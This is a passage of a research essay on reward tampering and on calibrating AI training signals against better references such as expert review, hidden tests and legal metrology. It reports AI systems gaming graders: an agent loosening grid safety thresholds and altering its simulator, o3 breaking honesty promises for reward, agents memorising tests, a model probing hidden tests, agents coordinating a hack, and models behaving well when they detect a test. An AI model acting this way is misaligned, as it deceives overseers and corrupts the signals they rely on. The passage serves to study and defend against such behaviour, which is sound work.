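Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that any fixed reward for outcomes becomes dangerous once the learner is capable enough. They call such rewards consequentialist, in contrast to rewards for the actions themselves, such as a reward for imitating what a person would do. Most of Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards are consequentialist, since they score outcomes and leave the learner to find out how to achieve them.

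In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded when there are few outages and the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. A less competent agent would be safer, because it would struggle to get any change to the software accepted.

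The paper calls a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold that an agent knowing nothing about the world or people's wishes could have reached. Its main theorem says that to avoid catastrophe, the reward must contain at least

D / a

bits of information about what people want. Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. D is larger when acceptable results are rarer among those that an agent with an arbitrary goal would produce.

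How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal would produce a value of about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With a at one in a million, the reward needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a developer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes because they suppose specifying one outcome might take terabytes. They also assume that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, except within groups of similar outcomes. That seems too pessimistic, since someone who knows that a blackout in Leeds is bad can infer a good deal about how bad a flood in Lyon would be. The theorem gives conditions under which a fixed reward would be unsafe, but whether real developers face them remains open.

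The paper also proves that a learner under tight enough limits can do better than the uninformed agent, even when the reward contains very little information. Developers commonly impose such limits by stopping training early or keeping the model close to its original version. The proof agrees with the results on over-optimisation, but the limits conflict with Silver and Sutton's ambition, because a learner that stays close to what it did before is less likely to find the strategies that no human rater would have recognised.

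### Feedback that the learner can move

After a user takes a beta blocker, the wristband still measures heart rate correctly. The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that this part of the process is always safe, because nothing the learner does can alter a reward on its way from the source. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, dropped this assumption. At each step in their formalism, the learner acts and submits a query, such as asking how good the action was. A person or program produces the true feedback, D, and the learner receives

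observed feedback = c(state of the world, query, D)

The corruption function, c, describes how the feedback can change before it reaches the learner. If c always returns D, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. But the learner's actions affect the state of the world. If the learner can bring about a state in which c returns a large number whatever D is, it can earn a high reward without doing the task.

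REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world that stores all feedback in physical objects. In the main version, the feedback is the distance between two blocks along one axis, so blocks 3 units apart mean a reward of 3. The learner is supposed to collect apples worth 1 or 10 points each, but it can also pick up the blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the current reading, because the program repositions that block when it writes the next reward. Moving the other block also shifts every later reading.

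A learner trained on these rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. A second learner imitated demonstrations, which also reached it through a movable object. It collected apples and left the object alone. A third received advice on how good each action was and always chose the action with the best immediate advice. It collected apples until doing so happened to bring it next to a block, and then picked up the block.

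Outside the simulation, a memory chip, a form or a person's opinion may take the place of the blocks. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that encourages its user to play addictive games. The user becomes easier to please and sincerely gives higher ratings, but the assistant was supposed to serve the preferences the user had before.

Silver and Sutton define grounded rewards as signals that arise from the environment, but the learner also acts on the environment, so it may be able to tamper with them. If nothing in the environment could affect a signal, the learner couldn't tamper with it that way, but the signal would also contain no information about what the learner had done. Developers can still make tampering harder. A program that plays Go can only place stones, so it can't reach the code that counts the points, but an AI agent that can run commands on a computer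 may have many ways to reach the program that scores it.

REALab also lets researchers measure corruption by comparing the value the program stored with the value the learner later received. But Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback working. The difference may not matter to someone who relies on the received value, since it is wrong in either case.

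### Fake diamonds

A learner can corrupt a reward by changing the information that the reward program receives, without touching the program itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this input tampering and distinguishes it from changes to the program. For example, a self-driving car might discover a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stop driving. In the paper's main example, a learner earns points by pushing diamonds into a goal area, but it can also stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens, which the unchanged program counts as diamonds.

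Under the paper's definition, a learner tampers with the input when it pushes the relation between what matters and what the program observes outside the range the designer intended. Turning the camera also changes this relation, but keeps it within that range. The definition therefore works only if someone has specified the conditions in which the signal is supposed to be good evidence. Lending the wristband to a fitter friend is input tampering, because the readings are supposed to come from the user. Everitt and colleagues would call taking a beta blocker gaming the reward instead, since the wristband still measures the right person's heart rate.

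They analyse the learner's incentives with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A learner can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. Here, the action affects the lens, the lens affects the image, and the image affects the reward, so tampering with the lens may increase the reward. If a designer removes every such path, the incentive disappears, however capable the learner becomes. But a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists. A learner that also uses the camera to find its way has a reason to keep the lens clear, though it loses that reason if the reward program has its own camera.

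One proposed remedy is to base the reward on what the learner believes about the world instead of on the camera image. A learner that has covered its lens with fake diamonds may still need to know where the real ones are to predict what it will see once the lens is clear. A reward based on that belief wouldn't count the fakes. But computing it would require interpreting the learner's internal state correctly, so the developer would have to work out how that state relates to the diamonds, as with any other instrument.

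### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced learner may tamper even if the original reward is perfect. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the learner's reward is the number the camera reads.

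The learner has to work out whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both theories predict the same rewards, so a learner that starts out 99% confident in the box theory will still be 99% confident after a million rewards.

An experiment can separate the box theory from the camera theory. The learner writes 1 on a piece of paper and holds it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.3. The box theory predicts a reward of 0.3, and the camera theory predicts 1. The learner gets 1, so it abandons the box theory. The opposite result was impossible, because every reward the learner receives comes through the camera. Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute" the hypothesis that the reward itself mattered. From then on, the learner tries to control what the camera sees.

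Cohen and Hutter think such a learner would endanger people, because it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, accidents and human interference. This assumes that the learner plans far ahead, has no strong built-in belief in the box theory, and can test the camera theory without risking much reward. The threat to humanity also depends on the learner being able to defeat people who try to stop it.

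The argument resembles the coordination problem. An instrument maker who has only a mercury thermometer can't refute the theory that temperature is just the height of the mercury, because every test relies on the same mercury column. A strict operationalist would accept that theory, and the camera theory is much the same view applied to a goal. Scientists got around the problem by comparing different kinds of thermometer. The learner can check facts about the world in a similar way, by using a second camera to see that the box still displays 0.3 behind the paper.

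But a second camera doesn't help with the choice of goal. The learner may know that the world hasn't improved and still learn that the paper brings a reward of 1. If the developer combines both cameras' readings into one reward, the same problem applies to the combined number. Scientists could reject the mercury thermometer because they wanted to know about temperature before they had a good way to measure it. Cohen and colleagues' learner has no such prior interest in the state of the world, so it has no reason to favor the box. The frog's brain presents the same distality problem, except that here the answer determines what the learner will do.

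### The button and the wire

The argument assumes that the learner chooses whatever it predicts will bring the most reward. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the hosts object that training with rewards may not produce a system that pursues reward. Many learning systems choose a plan using a learned estimate of how good things are, shaped by past rewards, rather than the true reward itself.

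Suppose a learner gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button, which sends a signal to the learner through a hidden wire. After many rewards, the learner's estimate assigns a high value to button presses. The learner may understand that it could get the same signal by opening the wall and connecting the wire directly. But it judges that plan by its current estimate, which assigns no value to a connected wire and may assign a negative value to damaging the button. Similarly, many people refuse addictive drugs because they know the drugs would feel good and make them want more.

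This is a good reply to the claim that every advanced learner must tamper, because a learner can understand how a reward works without wanting it. But the reply holds only until the learner connects the wire, whether by accident or while exploring. Once it does, it gets the reward, and its estimate shifts in favour of connecting the wire again.

It is also hard to make a learner value the button and nothing closer to the reward. A crude learner might be just as attracted to a video of someone pressing the button. Further training would correct this, because no reward follows the video. But that training also favours whatever produces the reward, and the wire produces it more reliably than the button. People may avoid the equivalent mistake partly because evolution shaped what they care about over many lifetimes, outside any one person's learning. A developer would need a substitute for evolution's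 role.

A learner that never touched the wire might still disappoint its developer. A button press was supposed to indicate that someone was pleased with the learner's work, but a learner that values button presses has a reason to press the button itself and to keep other people away from it.

### Models that follow their graders

Experiments on language models now provide some evidence about what training makes a system pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models follow the grader, the automated process that scores their work, or the developer. Both kinds of model behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents describing a grader that rewards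 one thing and company leaders who want the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whether the model does what the grader rewards or what the developer wants.

To check the method, they first trained models to please a known authority, such as users or company leaders. In short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

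| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on software tests similarly raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86.

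These results come from programming tasks, and the o3 versions weren't the ones OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have affected behaviour in other ways. Early in training, both sets made the model break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. But that can't easily explain why the gap between the two copies grew so much.

Højmark and colleagues also describe Anthropic's findings on newer models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it earn rewards.

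None of this proves that the models want reward in Cohen's sense. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Following a grader's preferences is also much less drastic than taking control of the grader, but a model's interest in scoring can cause trouble without such a takeover. Højmark and colleagues report that when the evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. AI agents can also take much more drastic action. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face that OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another.

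A model that follows its grader is also hard to detect with ordinary tests, because it will behave well wherever it expects good behaviour to score well. Højmark and colleagues saw this when they told models in the prompt what the grader preferred and what users preferred. One model recognised the situation as a test and chose what the users preferred, reasoning that graders would reward this.

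## How could a training signal be calibrated?

A developer could calibrate a training signal much as a hospital calibrates a thermometer, by comparing it with a better measure, estimating the error, and repeating the comparison when conditions change. This is harder for a training signal because the chain of comparisons has to end at something like usefulness or health, and no national institute keeps a standard for such things. The learner also changes during training, so an earlier comparison may no longer apply. Parts of such a chain already exist, mostly in software.

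### Tal's four lessons

In his article on medical machine learning, Tal draws four lessons from metrology. Labels are stand-ins for the target, even when nobody made a mistake in collecting them. The gap between the best possible label and the target is a separate error from those caused by bad records or faulty tests. That gap affects fairness as well as accuracy. Closing it requires knowledge of the field.

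Making a model fairer often lowers its accuracy as measured against the labels, but it can bring the predictions closer to what people wanted to know. If a hospital corrects its pneumonia model so that asthmatics get beds first, the predictions will match the death records less well but will better estimate who would die under equal care, which is what the physicians wanted to know. Similarly, if a test requires a function name that nobody asked for, a score that accepts other names will agree less with the test but will better measure whether the code does what was asked.

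These lessons suggest a procedure. The developer writes down the target, including the conditions under which it applies, and lists every proxy between the target and the number used in training. The developer then estimates the error at each link in this chain and reports a value for the target with a margin of uncertainty. Finally, as in ordinary metrology, the developer recalibrates when conditions change.

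Tal's example of clocks shows why the report should be about the target. A laboratory that calibrates an ordinary clock against a caesium fountain accounts for the fountain's known bias and uncertainty, because copying its ticks would copy its errors too. The definition of the second therefore remains the standard for both clocks. A developer who trains a score to match a test suite and reports only how often the two agree hasn't accounted for the test suite's own bias and uncertainty.

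### A chain for a coding assistant

Suppose a company wants its coding assistant to write useful patches, meaning changes to a program that save the user time over the next year compared with working without the assistant. The chain might look like this:

| Signal | Reference | How to compare them |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score | Test suite | Run the tests on patches that have a score |
| Test suite | Expert review | Ask experts to review patches that passed |
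| Expert review | Usefulness to the user | Follow the patches after people start using them |
| Usefulness to the user | None | People have to decide what counts as useful |

The learned score is the easiest to check, because a computer can run tests on thousands of patches overnight. The check is worth making, because *OSReward* (2026) examined 27 AI judges of agents that operate computers and found that their main error was to report success when the agent had failed.

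The next link has been studied more. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 patches by AI models released in 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some patches were badly written, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) took requirements from real code reviews and found that 221 of 644 repairs that passed the functional tests violated at least one of those requirements.

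Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject correct work because they require details missing from the instructions, and others accept incomplete work. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, the broken tasks those models passed must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

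The maintainers were an imperfect reference too. METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had really accepted, without saying who wrote them, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% gets 50%. This is a sensible correction, but it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 10% of bad ones, the share of good patches is

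(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 41%

With only 47 patches, the 68% also has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR leaves out of its margins.

The link from expert review to usefulness is much weaker. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 proposed changes, in which an author's history with the project and ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a study of 1,210 accepted bug fixes, which found that acceptance was a poor predictor of later code quality.

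Asking users doesn't settle the matter either. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but that error is a reason not to treat users' impressions as the final standard. A randomised experiment can measure the average time saved, though it can't score a single patch. No experiment can determine how to weigh an hour saved today against a bug next year. People have to choose that weighting as part of defining usefulness, just as they chose caesium to define the second.

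The developer can still report what the existing links support. Suppose 80% of patches pass under the learned score, and a comparison shows that this rate is 5 points higher than the tests' pass rate, with a standard error of 2. Subtracting those 5 points and METR's 24, which have a standard error of 2.7, leaves 51%. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(2² + 2.7²), or about 3.4 points. An honest developer would report that maintainers would probably accept about half the patches, and that nobody has measured how useful those patches are.

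The correction would also need a date, because it could be off by about ten points a year later. METR found that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments grew by 9.6 points a year as models improved. This estimate is shaky, with a standard error of 5.5, and it falls to 4.1 when METR counts only models that were the best available when released.

### What measurement institutes have published

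National measurement institutes have started to work on AI, but mostly on the lower links of such chains. In the post *Calibration in machine learning*, Levene, a scientist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), explains that calibration in machine learning means comparing a model's stated probabilities with the frequencies in a set of validation data, rather than comparing a device with a better standard. A model is calibrated in this sense if it rains on 70% of the days when it gives a 70% chance of rain. But a reward model that predicts that 80% of raters will prefer an answer can also be perfectly calibrated, even if the raters are wrong.

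*A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025), which has an NPL author, argues that a model's output can become part of a traceability chain if someone evaluates the output's uncertainty. One example is detecting irregular heartbeats from the kind of light signal a wristband records.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made "measure" one of the four functions of its 2023 framework for managing AI risks, but listed the lack of agreed measurement methods as one obstacle. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends metrology as the foundation for evaluating AI, and says that current testing has few systematic ways to account for the people and organisations that use AI.

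### Correcting many cheap labels with a few good ones

Experts are too expensive to review every patch, so researchers have looked for ways to combine a few expert labels with many cheap ones. The best-known method, prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023. Its basic form is

estimate = average of all the cheap labels + average of (expert label − cheap label) in a small sample

Suppose an AI judge approves 60% of 10,000 patches. Experts review 200 of them, chosen at random. They reject 12 that the judge approved and approve 4 that it rejected. The judge therefore overstates the approval rate by 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 56%. Its standard error is about 2 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 expert reviews alone. Without the judge, it would take about three times as many expert reviews to get the same precision.

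The gain depends on the quality of the judge. If the experts had rejected 48 of the patches that the judge approved, the estimate would fall to 38%. The correction would still work, but the standard error would be 3.3 points, hardly better than using the experts alone. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), language models tend to give uniform judgements and avoid the ends of the scale. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) corrects for judges' bias statistically instead of trying to build a better judge. It tests the approach on a public benchmark and in a live product experiment.

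Correcting an average is enough for a report but not for training. Subtracting 4 points from every reward would usually leave training unchanged, because common methods compare each reward with the average of its group. To correct the training signal, the company would need to know which patches the judge overrates.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore correct the update to the model instead of the score. On the examples that have both kinds of label, they compute the update that each kind would produce. The difference shows how the cheap labels are steering training wrong, and they use it to adjust the update from the large set. But with few human labels, that difference is itself very noisy. Their theory gives the best share of the correction to apply as

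B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the bias in the update from the cheap labels, n is the number of human labels, and S is the noise per human label that the cheap labels can't explain. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, a developer with 50 human labels should apply a third of the correction, and one with 1,000 should apply about 90%.

In one test, Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model with human labels for 1% of the examples and cheap labels for the rest. A fifth of the cheap labels were wrong, yet the model predicted 77% of preferences correctly, compared with 64% for a model trained on the human labels alone. The errors were random, which makes them easier to handle than a consistent bias. But the method also did well when the cheap labels came from smaller reward models that favoured certain styles. With human labels for 5% of examples, accuracy rose from 66% to between 73% and 78%.

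In one experiment, labels from an untrained model raised accuracy from 66% to 71%, although they agreed with people only half the time. This is hard to explain, because such labels contain no information about what people prefer. Part of the improvement may come from some other feature of the method.

The experts' sample must also represent the model's current answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes that researchers choose what to label without regard to earlier results. Training also makes an earlier sample less representative, because it changes the model's answers. When Frankel and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics, they re-estimated the correction at every step, using new answers scored by both an exact checker and a fallible reward model. The model got 72% of new problems right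 when the checker was available for 5% of the training problems, and 75% when it was available for 30%.

Experts can't review answers at every training step, but they may not need to. If the difference between a score and an expert's rating typically varies by 1 point from answer to answer, 100 new reviews give the average difference to within about 0.1. That would easily detect the 3-point rise in flattery in the earlier chatbot example. Reviewers should check additional high-scoring answers, because rare, large errors collect among them and training pushes the model toward such answers.

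### Tests that the learner never sees

A developer can also keep a reference measure out of training. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a data-reading program to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, for instance by having a database join two tables and group the results in one query.

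The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often did much worse on the hidden ones. For tasks under 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 points. For tasks over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap.

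An honest programmer can also write features that work separately and fail together, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise says that failing hidden tests isn't in itself evidence of hacking. The distinction matters less for calibration, because the visible tests overstate how well the program works whether or not the agent was hacking, and the hidden tests provide an estimate of how much.

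Hidden tests miss some faults as well. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports three cases in which Claude Code took a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem but passed both the visible and the hidden tests, because the test cases were badly distributed. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) treats a hidden-test pass as an operational outcome, not as a complete measure of whether an agent fixed the problem.

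### Signals with different faults

Adding more judges of the same kind helps little if they make the same mistakes. The judges in *OSReward* all tended to report false successes, so a vote among them would too. Repeated answers from a single model are no more independent. Some developers reward a model for giving the answer it gives most often, and *TRUER* (2026) shows that this signal improves when a second model, trained on a limited set of known answers, learns to spot when the most common answer is wrong and a less common one is right.

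For the coding assistant, signals with different faults might include tests, reviewers and crash reports. A patch that stores the expected answers will pass the tests, but a reviewer will probably notice. A patch with a persuasive explanation may convince the reviewer and still crash.

How the developer combines these signals also matters. Suppose one patch scores 4 on both tests and review, while another exploits the tests and scores 10 on tests but 0 on review. The second patch has the higher average, 5 to 4. If the developer uses the lower of the two scores instead, the first patch wins, 4 to 0. A learner can then gain only by raising whichever score is lower, though it may eventually find a way to exploit both.

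### Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme

Silver and Sutton propose a scheme that resembles calibration. A neural network would convert the learner's interactions with the user and the environment into a reward that depends on the user's goal. Users would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and their reports would adjust the network. The lower level of the scheme optimizes for signals from the environment, and the upper level optimizes for user feedback. A small amount of human data could then guide a large amount of learning.

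This scheme has the same structure as prediction-powered inference, which uses a few good labels to correct many less reliable ones. But calibration needs a reference that is better than the instrument, and satisfaction isn't always a better measure of health than heart rate. The scheme also doesn't estimate the remaining error or check the users' reports.

Critics have a more fundamental objection. Even if the network can build rewards from 100 signals in any proportion, a good way of choosing among those rewards doesn't help if a sufficiently capable learner would do something terrible, such as forcing the user to exercise, whichever one it was maximising. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say that the users' feedback can also be seen as the learner's overall objective, but then the learner could do well by pressuring users into giving good ratings. A correction would also come too late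 if the learner's plan included preventing it.

An instrument only has to be accurate over the range where it is used. A hospital thermometer, for example, has to be accurate near body temperature, not in a furnace. Similarly, a reward only has to be right about the behaviour that the learner can reach before the next correction. A reward that would be disastrous if a learner pursued it without limit might be safe if the learner is corrected after a week.

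I find this reply convincing for weak learners and harms that users notice quickly and can undo. It doesn't cover liver damage that nobody feels, or a learner that can do something irreversible within the week. It also requires limiting the learner to the speed of the corrections, which gives up some of the autonomy that Silver and Sutton want. The scheme would come closer to real calibration if the upper level included evidence that doesn't depend on the user's mood. For example, a clinic could examine a random 1% of users each year, and the developer could compare the results with the rewards.

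### Petrol pumps and diesel cars

Most calibration assumes that nobody is trying to distort the reading. Officials who work in legal metrology, the regulation of measurements by law, can't assume this, because the owner of a petrol pump makes money whenever it reads high. They approve the pump's design, seal the parts that someone would have to adjust to change the reading, and test the pump unannounced with a container of known volume. In the United States, a pump in service is allowed an error of up to 6 cubic inches in 5 gallons, or about 0.5%. A station can also be at fault if its pumps mostly err in the owner's favour, even when each one is within the limit. A similar rule would suit training signals, because a learner also pushes errors in one direction.

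Seals and inspections aren't enough if the cheat knows what the test will be. In 1998, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged four men over petrol pumps containing chips that overcharged customers. According to the prosecutors, the pumps delivered the correct amount at exactly 5 and 10 gallons, the quantities inspectors normally used. The scheme was discovered when drivers complained that they had paid for more petrol than their tanks could hold.

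Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable exhaust analysers. Two were Volkswagens that had met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so it was unlikely that the roads or the analysers explained the high readings. Volkswagen's software recognised a laboratory test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. The company admitted this in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

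Better calibration of the laboratory's analysers would not have revealed the problem, because they already measured the exhaust correctly. Researchers found it by measuring in the conditions that people cared about. AI developers face a similar difficulty when a model recognises a test, as some of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied did. One solution is to let the assistant finish its ordinary work and only then choose at random which patches the experts will review, so that nothing marks a patch as a test while the assistant is writing it.

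### When the check becomes a target

The developer could then use the results to penalize tricks that the experts catch. If experts review 2% of patches and a trick earns 1 extra point each time, the penalty must be more than 50 points to outweigh the gain on average, even if the experts never miss the trick in the patches they review. But adding this penalty to the reward makes the experts' verdict part of the training signal, so the learner can now gain by writing patches whose faults experts overlook.

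Regulators have the same problem. After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union added an on-road test to its approval of new cars in 2017, initially allowing 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. The test is harder to cheat than the old one, but it also has published rules about routes, temperatures and driving style, and manufacturers now design cars to pass it.

Keeping the check out of the reward slows this process but doesn't stop it. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of its assistant and releases the one that does best on 93 hidden tests, the average number per task in SpecBench. If every version has a true pass rate of 70%, each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 9 points above its true rate. The company can get an unbiased figure by testing the chosen version on new hidden tests, provided it doesn't choose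 again if it dislikes the result.

Selection of this kind is far weaker than training. Choosing one version out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about the hidden tests, while training may use millions of rewards. A reference measure can therefore remain useful through many such decisions, but each one makes it somewhat less useful, and the developer eventually has to write new tests or find new reviewers, which also need checking. METR checked its maintainers with human patches that the projects had already accepted, but maintainers had made those decisions too, so the check still relied on maintainers' judgment.
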